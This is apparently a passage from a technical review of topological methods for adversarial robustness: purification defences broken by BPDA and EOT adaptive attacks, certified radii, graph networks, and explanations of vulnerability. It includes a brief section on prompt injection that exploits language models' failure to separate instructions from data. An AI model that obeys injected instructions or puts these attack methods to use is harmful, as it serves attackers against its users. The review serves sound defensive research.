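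Training on a fixed loss can tolerate occasional jumps, and a standard method provably converges. But Wong and colleagues point out that jumps make training unstable when the loss keeps changing, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Adversarial training has the same difficulty, because the attacks change whenever the network does.

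They solve this by computing barcodes for many samples of four points instead of one large cloud. Four points are enough to form a loop, and each sample has at most one 1-bar. The bar depends on each point's distances to the farthest and second-farthest of the other three. The loop is born at the largest of the four second-farthest distances and dies at the smallest of the four farthest distances. If the birth isn't smaller than the death, there is no loop. In the unit square, every corner has a farthest distance of √2 and a second-farthest distance of 1, so the bar runs from 1 to √2.

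Two clouds can then be compared by the maximum mean discrepancy between the distributions of their small-sample bars. Wong and colleagues prove that the gradient of this discrepancy is continuous if the data have smooth densities and the networks have continuous derivatives. The second condition excludes ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero.

In a test that moved random points into the shape of a circle, 100 training steps with full barcodes took 2.0 seconds for 256 points and 10.4 seconds for 512. With 1,024 small samples instead, 100 steps took 0.61 seconds for either number of points. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since the small-sample method runs entirely on a graphics processor and the full-barcode software doesn't.

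Using small samples also changes what the method measures. For clusters, it uses samples of two points, whose only finite bar is the distance between them, so its cluster summary is the distribution of all pairwise distances rather than the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. This may still be useful, since adding the topological term raised a classifier's accuracy from 71.1% to 96.6% with 200 labelled MNIST images. The method reduces the compute needed to train a topological defence, but the main experiments cover matching shapes, generating images and learning from few labels, and don't test whether such a defence would work.

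### Purifying the input

One purification defence tries to remove the attack by replacing each input image with the closest image a generative model can produce. The model generates each image from a list of numbers called a latent code.

Topology limits how well such a projection can work. Many generative models draw their codes from a Gaussian distribution, so the codes form a connected space, and a continuous function maps a connected space to a connected set. If the real images form two separate clusters, a generator that reaches both must also produce images between them. This problem may be common in practice. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images lie on a union of several manifolds (smooth, lower-dimensional surfaces).

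Suppose the real data are one-dimensional and lie at −1 and 1. A continuous generator with a connected latent space that outputs both values must also output everything in between. If an attack moves an input from −1 to −0.1, the closest real value is still −1, but the generator can output −0.1, so the projection leaves the input there. A generator with two separate latent components could match the data's topology by outputting only −1 and 1, and the projection would then return the input to −1. But if the attack had moved the input past the midpoint, to 0.1 for example, the projection would return 1 and the attack would still succeed.

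Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025), in *TopoReformer*, built a purifier for optical character recognition, which converts pictures of text into characters. It starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. An extra loss compares distances between the images in a batch with distances between their codes:

L_t = ½ Σ_{T_X} (d_X − d_Z)² + ½ Σ_{T_Z} (d_X − d_Z)².

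Here d_X is the distance between two images and d_Z is the distance between their codes. T_X is the set of pairs that determine the bars of the images, and T_Z is the corresponding set for the codes. For clusters, these pairs are the edges of the two minimum spanning trees.

A second network, the Reformer, adjusts the reconstruction to suit the classifier, using the autoencoder's latent code, which it receives through an auxiliary module. Kumar and colleagues trained all the parts on clean images only. They argue that the topological loss preserves strokes and the loops within characters. But each point in the loss is a whole image, so a loop among the points is unrelated to the hole in a handwritten 0. The loss constrains the spacing of images in a training batch, and the purifier doesn't compute the topology of images it receives after training.

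The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine precision and recall. Clean accuracy was about 98% on MNIST and 94% on EMNIST letters.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, defended | EMNIST, no defence | EMNIST, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 0.01 per pixel | 96.62 | 97.62 | 72.66 | 83.79 |
| Carlini–Wagner, strong setting | 4.30 | 75.15 | 33.85 | 68.82 |
| EOT | 3.38 | 90.73 | 1.42 | 73.28 |
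| EOT with BPDA | 3.21 | 64.71 | 1.36 | 58.92 |
| BPDA | 4.44 | 15.65 | 2.03 | 12.77 |

The PGD result on MNIST is uninformative because the attack barely affected the undefended classifier. Its perturbation limit of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, less than a third of what Mi and colleagues allowed on photographs.

The last three rows are adaptive attacks. EOT (expectation over transformation) averages gradients over random changes to defeat defences that rely on randomness. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) approximates the parts of a defence that block gradients, so that gradients can pass through. BPDA alone reduced the defended model's F1 score to 15.65% on MNIST and 12.77% on EMNIST.

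Kumar and colleagues stress the EOT result and conclude that the defence doesn't work by obscuring gradients. But BPDA, the attack designed to reveal obscured gradients, defeats the defence. An attacker can choose the most effective method, so the defence should be judged by its lowest scores. Even those may overstate its robustness, because adding EOT to BPDA made the attack much less effective, which suggests that the attacks were not well tuned. The purifier consists of neural networks, so an attacker could also compute gradients through all of it.

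The topological autoencoder had mixed results in the ablation. Under the strong Carlini–Wagner attack, it alone raised the MNIST score from 4.30% to 48.51%. On EMNIST, it lowered the score from 33.85% to 27.71%, and the gain came only after adding the Reformer, which learns from the classifier's errors. The study should also have tested an ordinary autoencoder of the same size, trained without the topological loss, because compressing and reconstructing an image can remove a small perturbation without any topology.

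A separate test on pictures of words used the autoencoder without the Reformer against an attack disguised as a watermark. Across five text-recognition models, the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen text fell from 98.9–100% to 44.1–87.7%. This test comes closer to measuring the effect of the autoencoder alone, but it again includes no comparison with an ordinary version.

### A certified radius

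Certification calculates a radius around a given input and proves that no change within it can alter the classifier's answer. This proof replaces the search for stronger attacks. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues, 2025) provides such a proof for a classifier that takes a barcode as its input.

The proof requires every step of the classifier to have a known Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Ordinary neural networks also have Lipschitz constants, but they are usually huge and hard to compute.

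The first step turns the barcode into a list of numbers. In the version used for the reported results, these are half the bar lengths, sorted from longest to shortest. If two barcodes are a bottleneck distance η apart, each end of a matched bar moves by at most η, so its length changes by at most 2η and half its length by at most η. An unmatched bar is at most 2η long, so adding or removing it also changes an entry by at most η. Sorting doesn't increase the largest change, so this step has Lipschitz constant 1.

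Next comes a network built from unusual neurons. Instead of a weighted sum, each neuron computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any entry of x and the corresponding entry of w, plus a learned constant. By the triangle inequality, u can't change by more than the largest change in an entry of x. Stacking layers of such neurons keeps the constant at 1.

If the whole classifier has constant K, a change of η in the barcode moves each class score by at most Kη. Let M be the margin, the winning score minus the runner-up's. In the worst case, the winner falls by Kη while the runner-up rises by Kη, so the answer can't change as long as 2Kη < M, that is, for

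η < M / 2K.

(The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) Computing the radius takes only one run of the classifier.

For example, the unit square has one loop of length 0.414, so the list has the single entry r = 0.207. Let the score for "loop" be |r − 0| and the score for "no loop" be |r − 0.207|, both of which have the form of the neurons above. The scores are then 0.207 and 0, so the margin is 0.207. With K = 1, the certified radius is 0.207/2, or about 0.104 in bottleneck distance. By the stability bound, moving each corner by at most δ changes the barcode by at most 2δ, so the answer stays "loop" if every corner moves by less than 0.052.

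Agerberg and colleagues tested their Stable Rank Network on ORBIT5K, a collection of 5,000 synthetic point clouds. Each has 1,000 points in a unit square, generated by repeating a simple formula with one of five parameter values. The task is to identify which value produced the cloud, using only its 1-bars. They compared the network with their own reimplementation of PersLay, an existing neural network for barcodes. The table gives accuracy in percent when the barcode may change by a given bottleneck distance.

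| Classifier | No change | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Rank Network, certified | 79.6 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 74.6 | 51.3 |
| PersLay, under attack | 84.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

The certified figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, while the PersLay figures are upper bounds because a better attack might succeed more often. The Stable Rank Network is therefore more robust to changes in barcodes, although its clean accuracy is about five points lower.

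PersLay's collapse may be less severe in practice, because the attack edits barcodes directly, can add very short bars, and can produce barcodes that match no real point cloud. The certificate covers every barcode within the radius, including any that no real point cloud could produce.

Agerberg and colleagues multiplied all barcode coordinates by 1,000, after which clouds of different classes were on average 2.7 to 19.4 apart. If bars record the radii of balls around the points, as in the paper's definition, moving every point by 0.001 changes the scaled barcode by at most 1. The certificate would then guarantee a correct answer for 51.3% of test clouds if no point moves by more than a thousandth of the square's width.

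No attack, adaptive or otherwise, can break the guarantee within its radius. The experiment doesn't separate the barcode's contribution from the network's, because a Lipschitz network on other stable features would also provide certificates. The barcode determines which changes count as small. For example, shifting or rotating an entire point cloud can't affect the answer.

For the same reason, the method could miss an attack that swaps the positions of whole classes, so it is poorly suited to protecting an image classifier through its activation clouds. The certificate is useful when the input itself is a point cloud whose shape determines the correct answer, as in ORBIT5K.

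Attackers can also target topology directly, as *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) does with the persistent homology of 3D point clouds. In the paper's ablation, however, adding the topological term did not raise the attack's success rate, which was 99.19% with the misclassification term alone and 99.09% with both terms.

### When the input is a graph

A graph neural network classifies graphs such as molecules or social networks, so any topology it measures is that of the input, not of its hidden activations. *Topologically-Stabilized Graph Neural Networks* (Losic, 2025) adds a summary of each graph's clusters and loops to such a network. An additional loss term penalises the network if its output changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in that summary.

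The method described changes edges at random rather than searching for the most damaging ones, although the results table is labelled as adversarial. With 5% of edges perturbed, accuracy stayed at 89.0% on a set of Reddit discussion graphs and fell from 77.1% to 73.5% on proteins. On MUTAG, a small collection of molecules, it fell from 78.9% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of Pro-GNN, an existing robust method, fell less, from 77.2% to 68.4%.

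An ablation on the proteins suggests that the topological summary improves robustness less than the stability loss does. Under perturbation, the basic network lost 5.1 points of accuracy. It lost 4.2 with the topological features, 2.6 with the stability loss, and 3.6 with both. The model with both was only 0.3 points more accurate under perturbation than the model with just the stability loss, a difference of less than one graph in a test set of about 223.

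Even these figures may be too favourable. In the published pseudocode, the robustness test removes edges from the graph but still gives the network the topological summary of the intact graph. If the experiments followed this pseudocode, the perturbation did not affect part of the input. A fair test would recompute the summary after removing the edges.

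## Do topological changes explain why models are vulnerable?

A topological change could accompany every successful attack without causing any of the errors. To explain vulnerability, the change would have to occur before the error in the model's computation and predict which inputs and which models fail. Altering it while holding everything else fixed would also have to change robustness.

If the attack itself produces the topological change, the change can explain at most how that attack works, even if it comes before the error. A model is vulnerable before anyone attacks it, so the reason must lie in something the model already has, such as its weights or how it divides the input space among its answers.

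### The case for topology

Fay and colleagues make the broadest claims for language models. They argue that linear probes can separate clean from adversarial activations but can't explain what distinguishes them, whereas barcodes can. They also suggest that properties such as robustness are "quantifiable geometric characteristics of the representation space itself".

Several of their results support the idea that topological changes cause vulnerability. The difference appears in layer 1, long before the model produces an answer. They found it in six models and under two very different attacks, and the local spread of activations differed between injections the model executed and those it refused. For image classifiers, Goibert and colleagues propose that the cause is under-optimized edges, which exist before any attack.

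The early appearance is weak evidence because the two sets of texts differ in more than the attack. The local spread doesn't predict which injections succeed, and it isn't a topological measure. The barcode classifier classified perfectly for all six models, so its accuracy can't distinguish models that usually obey injected instructions from models that rarely do. The amount of compression might distinguish them, but Fay and colleagues don't report whether models with more compression obey more often.

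No one appears to have altered the topology of a language model's activations to test whether this changes its response to adversarial inputs. Such an experiment would be hard to interpret, because many arrangements of points share the same barcode. Depending on the method, restoring the clean barcode might return every activation to its original position or leave them all where they produce the wrong answer. Experiments on image classifiers don't settle the question either, because Goibert and colleagues pruned one small network without a matched control, and most tests of topological defences don't isolate the topological part.

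Fay and colleagues leave open whether compression is a general property of adversarial attacks. Their results describe how clean and adversarial activations differ, but determining whether those differences make models vulnerable requires other evidence.

### A linear counterexample

In the following counterexample, which is original to this report, every answer becomes wrong while the barcode stays exactly the same.

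Take a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and the score

f(x) = w · x,

where each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means the positive class. Suppose that every positive example has a score of +1 and every negative example a score of −1. The last step of most classifiers is linear, so the 10,000 inputs could also be the activations in the last hidden layer of a deep network.

An attack on a positive example lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each of the others by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so 10,000 changes lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. If the direction of each change were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundredth as much.

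The attack moves all positive examples by the same vector v. For any two of them,

(x + v) − (x′ + v) = x − x′,

so every distance between them stays the same, and so does every bar.

The attacker can also flip the negative examples by shifting them in the opposite direction. The weight vector w has length 1, and v equals −2w. Each positive example has the form w + u and each negative example the form −w + u, where u is perpendicular to w. The attack turns w + u into −w + u and vice versa, reflecting each example across the decision boundary. The squared distance between a positive and a negative example is 4 + ‖u − u′‖² both before and after the attack. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, but the barcode of the whole cloud, including both classes, doesn't change. Errors therefore don't require a change in the barcode.

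A change in the barcode isn't sufficient to change a label either. Doubling all activations doubles every bar and turns the scores into +2 and −2, so no label changes. A better statistic would ignore scale, but it could still change when no label does. The scores depend only on the direction w, so the points could gather into clusters or spread out into rings in the 9,999 perpendicular directions without changing any score. The barcode would change because it depends on all 10,000 directions equally.

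Nampoothiry and colleagues designed an attack on 3D point clouds in which one part of the objective rewards misclassification and a separate part rewards changes in the lifetimes of clusters, loops and cavities.

Real networks aren't linear, and an attack usually moves different inputs in different directions, so barcodes will often change in practice. The example rules out only the general claim that inputs fail because the barcode changes. That claim could still be true of a particular network, but it would need evidence from that network.

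### Topology relative to the decision boundary

A defender of the topological explanation can reply that these barcodes don't include the decision boundary, the surface where the model's predicted label changes. In the linear example, every attacked point crosses this boundary, so a description that included the boundary would record the crossing. Some researchers therefore study the topology of decision regions, each of which is the set of all inputs that the model gives the same label.

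Region topology could cause errors if a network can only learn connected regions. Suppose the images of class A form two separate groups, with class B between them. The network's region for A must then contain a passage from one group to the other. Images in this passage get the label A although no real image of A looks like them. If the passage runs close to images of B, a small change can push one of them into it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) attributes an argument of this kind to Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, who in 2018 related the connectedness of regions to the limited width of standard networks.

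Experiments do find connected decision regions. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues joined pairs of images with the same label by nearly straight paths that stayed within the region. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a closed loop and tried to stretch a surface across it, made of small patches, without leaving the region. If a new corner of a patch had the wrong label, their procedure moved it back into the region. If a patch failed the check for staying within the region, the procedure divided it into four.

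Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet classifiers and could fill all 6,000. As a control, they built a region with a known hole, and the procedure correctly failed to fill loops around it unless the hole was too small for the mesh to resolve. The result holds only for the sampled loops, and only at a finite resolution because they checked labels at selected points of each surface.

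This is evidence against the idea that networks fail because their regions are fragmented or full of holes. The study didn't measure robustness, but ordinary ImageNet classifiers are highly vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 0% for a standard ResNet-50. Swaminathan and Akgün stress that local vulnerability doesn't imply global fragmentation. A surface extends in only two directions at each point, while an ImageNet input of the usual size has 150,528 dimensions, so the surface can stay inside the region even when the boundary is very close in another direction.

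The linear classifier is the simplest example of this. Each of its regions is half of the space, connected and without holes, and a small change still flips every label. The passage argument can't be the whole explanation, since the linear classifier has no such passages. The argument may still apply to some networks, and one could test it by widening a network until it can learn disconnected regions.

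Distance to the decision boundary matters more directly than topological change. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) examines ordinary image compression, not topological compression. When compression is part of the processing, the decision region around an image shrinks, competing classes come closer, and attacks of the same size do more damage. The region can shrink without splitting or gaining a hole.

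*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) also studies the boundary, including the angles at which paths between images cross it. Its "persistence" describes how stable an image's label is under random noise of increasing size. This is a local property of the boundary, not the length of a bar as in persistent homology.

### Gradient size and input dimension

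The linear classifier fails because many small effects add up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extend this explanation to deep networks. If L is the network's loss and an attack may change each pixel by at most ε, then for small ε the attack can raise the loss by about

ε ‖∂L/∂x‖₁,

where ‖∂L/∂x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the loss's derivatives with respect to all pixels. In the linear example, the corresponding sum for the score is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and a change of 0.02 per input moves the score by 0.02 × 100 = 2.

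The sum tends to grow with the number of inputs d. Practitioners usually give a neuron's initial weights a typical size of 1/√d (0.01 in the example), so that its output stays in the same range whatever the number of inputs. Adding up d derivatives of that size gives d/√d = √d. With a million inputs instead of 10,000, the weights would be 0.001, and the attack would need to change each input by only 0.002.

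Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth occurs in a wide class of ReLU networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. They call the result independent of "network topology", meaning how the network is wired. The proof doesn't cover residual networks.

One experiment tested whether the pattern survives training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The larger images contained no new information, and the networks classified them with the same accuracy. But the gradients grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size until it disappeared.

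They also changed the gradients directly by penalizing their size in the training loss. Across several training methods, vulnerability followed the average gradient size so closely that the networks lay almost on one curve. The gradient explanation does well on the tests that the topological one fails. Gradients exist before the attack, they predict which networks are more vulnerable, and reducing them makes networks more robust. However, too strong a penalty lowers accuracy on clean images.

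The gradient explanation also comes close to restating the problem, because a large gradient means that a small change in the input has a large effect on the output. It becomes informative when it accounts for the large gradients, as the argument about initial weights does. The evidence for it comes from smaller attacks than most of those in the topological studies. The experiments that compare training methods limit changes to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the common limit of 8/255, and the straight-line approximation may fail for larger changes.

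In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied input dimension by reducing high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which keeps the subject of each image the same. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, in both standard and robust networks. Making the network choose a particular wrong class was only slightly harder than making it choose any wrong class, and the difference shrank at higher resolutions.

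They also examined a theory that blames high-dimensional space itself. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if pixel values fill the unit cube and a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then an image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial version with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)),

where n is the number of pixel values, γ is the mean squared change and U is the highest density of the class. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072. With a root-mean-square change of 8/255 and images spread evenly over the cube (U = 1), the probability exceeds 99.999%. But once U is above about 146,000, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. A class confined to less than 1/146,000 of the cube already has such a density. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the volume occupied by real image classes shrinks exponentially as resolution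 rises, so the assumption behind such guarantees fails. They leave open whether the vulnerability comes from the combination of geometry and data or from the architecture of the networks.

Large gradients could produce topological changes as a by-product, because they let an attack move activations a long way, and by the stability theorem only large movements can change long bars. Whether the bars change also depends on the directions of movement. If each input's activation moves in its own direction, the gaps between activations widen, as they do under random displacements, but if all the activations move together, the barcode stays the same. Two equally vulnerable networks could therefore show very different topological changes.

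Simple topology and vulnerability might also be linked through compressed networks, whose weights are concentrated in a few neurons or directions. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that this compression also concentrates a network's sensitivity in a few directions and makes the network easier to attack. If the same concentration simplified the shape of the activations, simple topology and vulnerability would have a common cause without either producing the other. But the study concerns the network's structure and doesn't test for the compression that Fay and colleagues describe.

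### Predictive but brittle features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to what networks learn from data. In their account, natural images contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the class but that people don't notice. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a change too small to make the image look different.

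This implies that a new network should learn to recognise ordinary dogs from altered images of cats. The cat images would be attacked until an existing network called them dogs, then labelled "dog". Every label would look wrong to a person, but the attacks would have added real features of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained this way do perform well on ordinary test images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, even when the attacks always aimed for the next class in the list, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

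*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, points out that the account also explains why an attack made for one network often fools another. Networks with different architectures learn the same brittle features because those features are useful for real images.

Crawford and colleagues argue that some attacks work differently. They call an adversarial image a "bug" if it exploits a weakness of one particular network rather than a feature of the data. To identify bugs, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting weights and measure how much the attack changes the copies' average output. They divide this change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the attack changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a value near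 0 indicates a bug.

The two kinds of adversarial image respond differently to harmless alterations such as small rotations and crops. After these alterations, 95.1% of ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label, compared with 3.9% of images made to fool only one network. Of the latter, 85.7% returned to their original label. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, weak attacks produced many bugs, while stronger ones mostly used features.

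Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes close to a causal test. They built a training set intended to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. In the replication, however, the resulting network classified only 2.0% of images correctly under attacks of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Bugs could account for part of this gap. Crawford and colleagues also found that the training set still contained non-robust features, so the experiment did not completely remove the proposed cause.

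Another account attributes vulnerability to how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one feature interferes with others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) narrows an inner layer of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, to test whether vulnerability is due only to lost capacity. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions fell from 77.2% to 50.2%. Adversarial robustness was low at every width, even the widest. Lost capacity therefore doesn't explain the vulnerability, although this comparison alone doesn't show that interference does.

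Under the feature account, an attack that adds the target class's features should move an image towards that class's cluster. Su and colleagues observed this cluster leaping, which can leave the barcode nearly unchanged. The feature account is harder to reconcile with Gebhart and colleagues' claim that attacks don't build the target class's structures, but their test on digits was very unlikely to detect such structures.

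Bugs might change the topology more than attacks that fool all the copies. If bugs send activations to places that no clean image reaches, those activations may end up farther apart. Computing separate barcodes for the two kinds of attack would test this. A difference would mean that the barcode reflects the kind of attack, even though both kinds cause errors.

### Regions with too many dimensions

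Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the enormous variety of inputs that a network assigns to each class. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. Most of these images look like noise to a person. To sample the set, they start from random pixels and change them step by step until the probability exceeds 0.9.

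They then measure how many directions the samples spread in. If the variances along the principal directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. The table shows the approximate results.

| Images | Natural images of one class | Images that the network assigns to one class | Available dimensions |
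|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 10 | 3,060 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 10 | 250 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 20 | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

CLIP gave a similar result at the larger image size, with a ratio above 135,000. This was true even when the "class" was a meaningless string of letters.

If a region extends in nearly every direction, any image should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

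(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. For D = 3,072, the distance is about 500 when d is small. It falls to about 50 when d equals D, according to their simulation. (The formula itself gives about 11 in that case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

The account predicts that networks with lower-dimensional regions are more robust and that their regions lie farther from random points. Both patterns appeared in 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In the most robust networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional regions produced samples that people could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

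The evidence that high dimension causes vulnerability is weaker than these correlations suggest. The networks differed in how their developers had trained them, and no one reduced the dimension of the regions while holding everything else fixed. The sampling method also links the two measurements, because a short distance helps to produce a high measured dimension. In a fragile network, a small change is enough for the network to classify random noise as a horse, so the sampling stops almost where it began. The samples then still look like random noise, which spreads in all directions, so their participation ratio is high.

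The participation ratio measures how evenly the sampled images spread out, not the region's dimension in the strict sense. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so each image in the region is surrounded by a small ball of images that also belong to the region, apart from the limits on pixel values. Strictly, then, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, even in a robust network.

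The ellipsoid explains the trend better than it explains actual attacks. An attack limited to 8/255 per pixel has a squared length of at most about 3, well below the simulated distance of 50. The formula also gives about 470 for 250 dimensions and 510 for 10, so reducing the dimension of the most robust networks to that of natural images would add little distance. Yet even the best network in the samples that Salvatore and colleagues show has a robust accuracy of only about 71%.

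Topological results could again follow from this account. A region that reaches almost everywhere has plenty of room for paths and surfaces, so loops like those of Swaminathan and Akgün would be easy to fill. Points in a cloud also tend to lie farther apart in higher dimensions. For n random points in a d-dimensional ball of radius R, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is at least about R · n^(−1/d). With 4,096 points, this is 0.44R in ten dimensions and 0.92R in a hundred. If attacks spread activations over more directions, 0-bars would lengthen even if the cloud's overall size stayed the same.

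### Prompt injection

These accounts concern small changes to images that push them across a boundary. Prompt injection is a different kind of failure, because anyone who reads the document can see the injected instruction, and the model would be right to follow it if it came from the user. Fay and colleagues themselves describe the attack as exploiting the model's inability to separate instructions from data.

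That inability partly explains the failure without any topology, because the prompt contains no reliable sign of which instructions the model should ignore. The change in the activation cloud may simply come from the added instructions. Researchers could test whether compression causes the failure by marking more clearly who wrote each part of the prompt. If the model then stopped obeying injected instructions while the clouds still showed compression, compression would not be sufficient for the attack to succeed.

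Salvatore and colleagues suggest that their account might extend to language, because a great many meaningless token sequences could make a model predict the same next word. This might help explain attacks that use gibberish, but it is less relevant to injections written in ordinary sentences.

### Separating causes from by-products

For image classifiers, the rival accounts can all be partly true. A network's large gradients may reflect its sensitivity to brittle features, and a network with large gradients will also assign many strange images to each class. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. The table compares each account's predictions and what researchers have changed to test it.

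| Proposed cause | Networks should be more vulnerable if | What researchers have changed | Possible effect on barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gradients | The loss changes steeply with the input | Gradient penalties and image size | Wider gaps if inputs move in different directions |
| Brittle features | They rely on patterns that small changes can reverse | The features in the training data | Little change if attacked images join another class's cluster |
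| Excess dimension | Their class regions spread in more directions | Nothing in isolation | Wider gaps if attacked activations spread in more directions |

One could test whether topology adds predictive information by measuring gradients, effective dimension and barcode changes in the same set of networks. If barcode changes predict robust accuracy on their own but not among networks with equally large gradients, they add no predictive information beyond the gradients, as one would expect of a by-product. If they still predict which networks fail when gradients are equally large, a topological explanation would deserve more attention.

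The next step would be to train pairs of networks with the same average gradient but different barcode changes under attack, and compare their robustness. The networks in each pair would also need the same clean accuracy and distances to the decision boundary, since either could affect the result. In the linear example, such pairs would be equally robust, because only the direction along w affects the answer. Finding out whether deep networks behave differently requires an experiment, and none of the topological studies has run this one.
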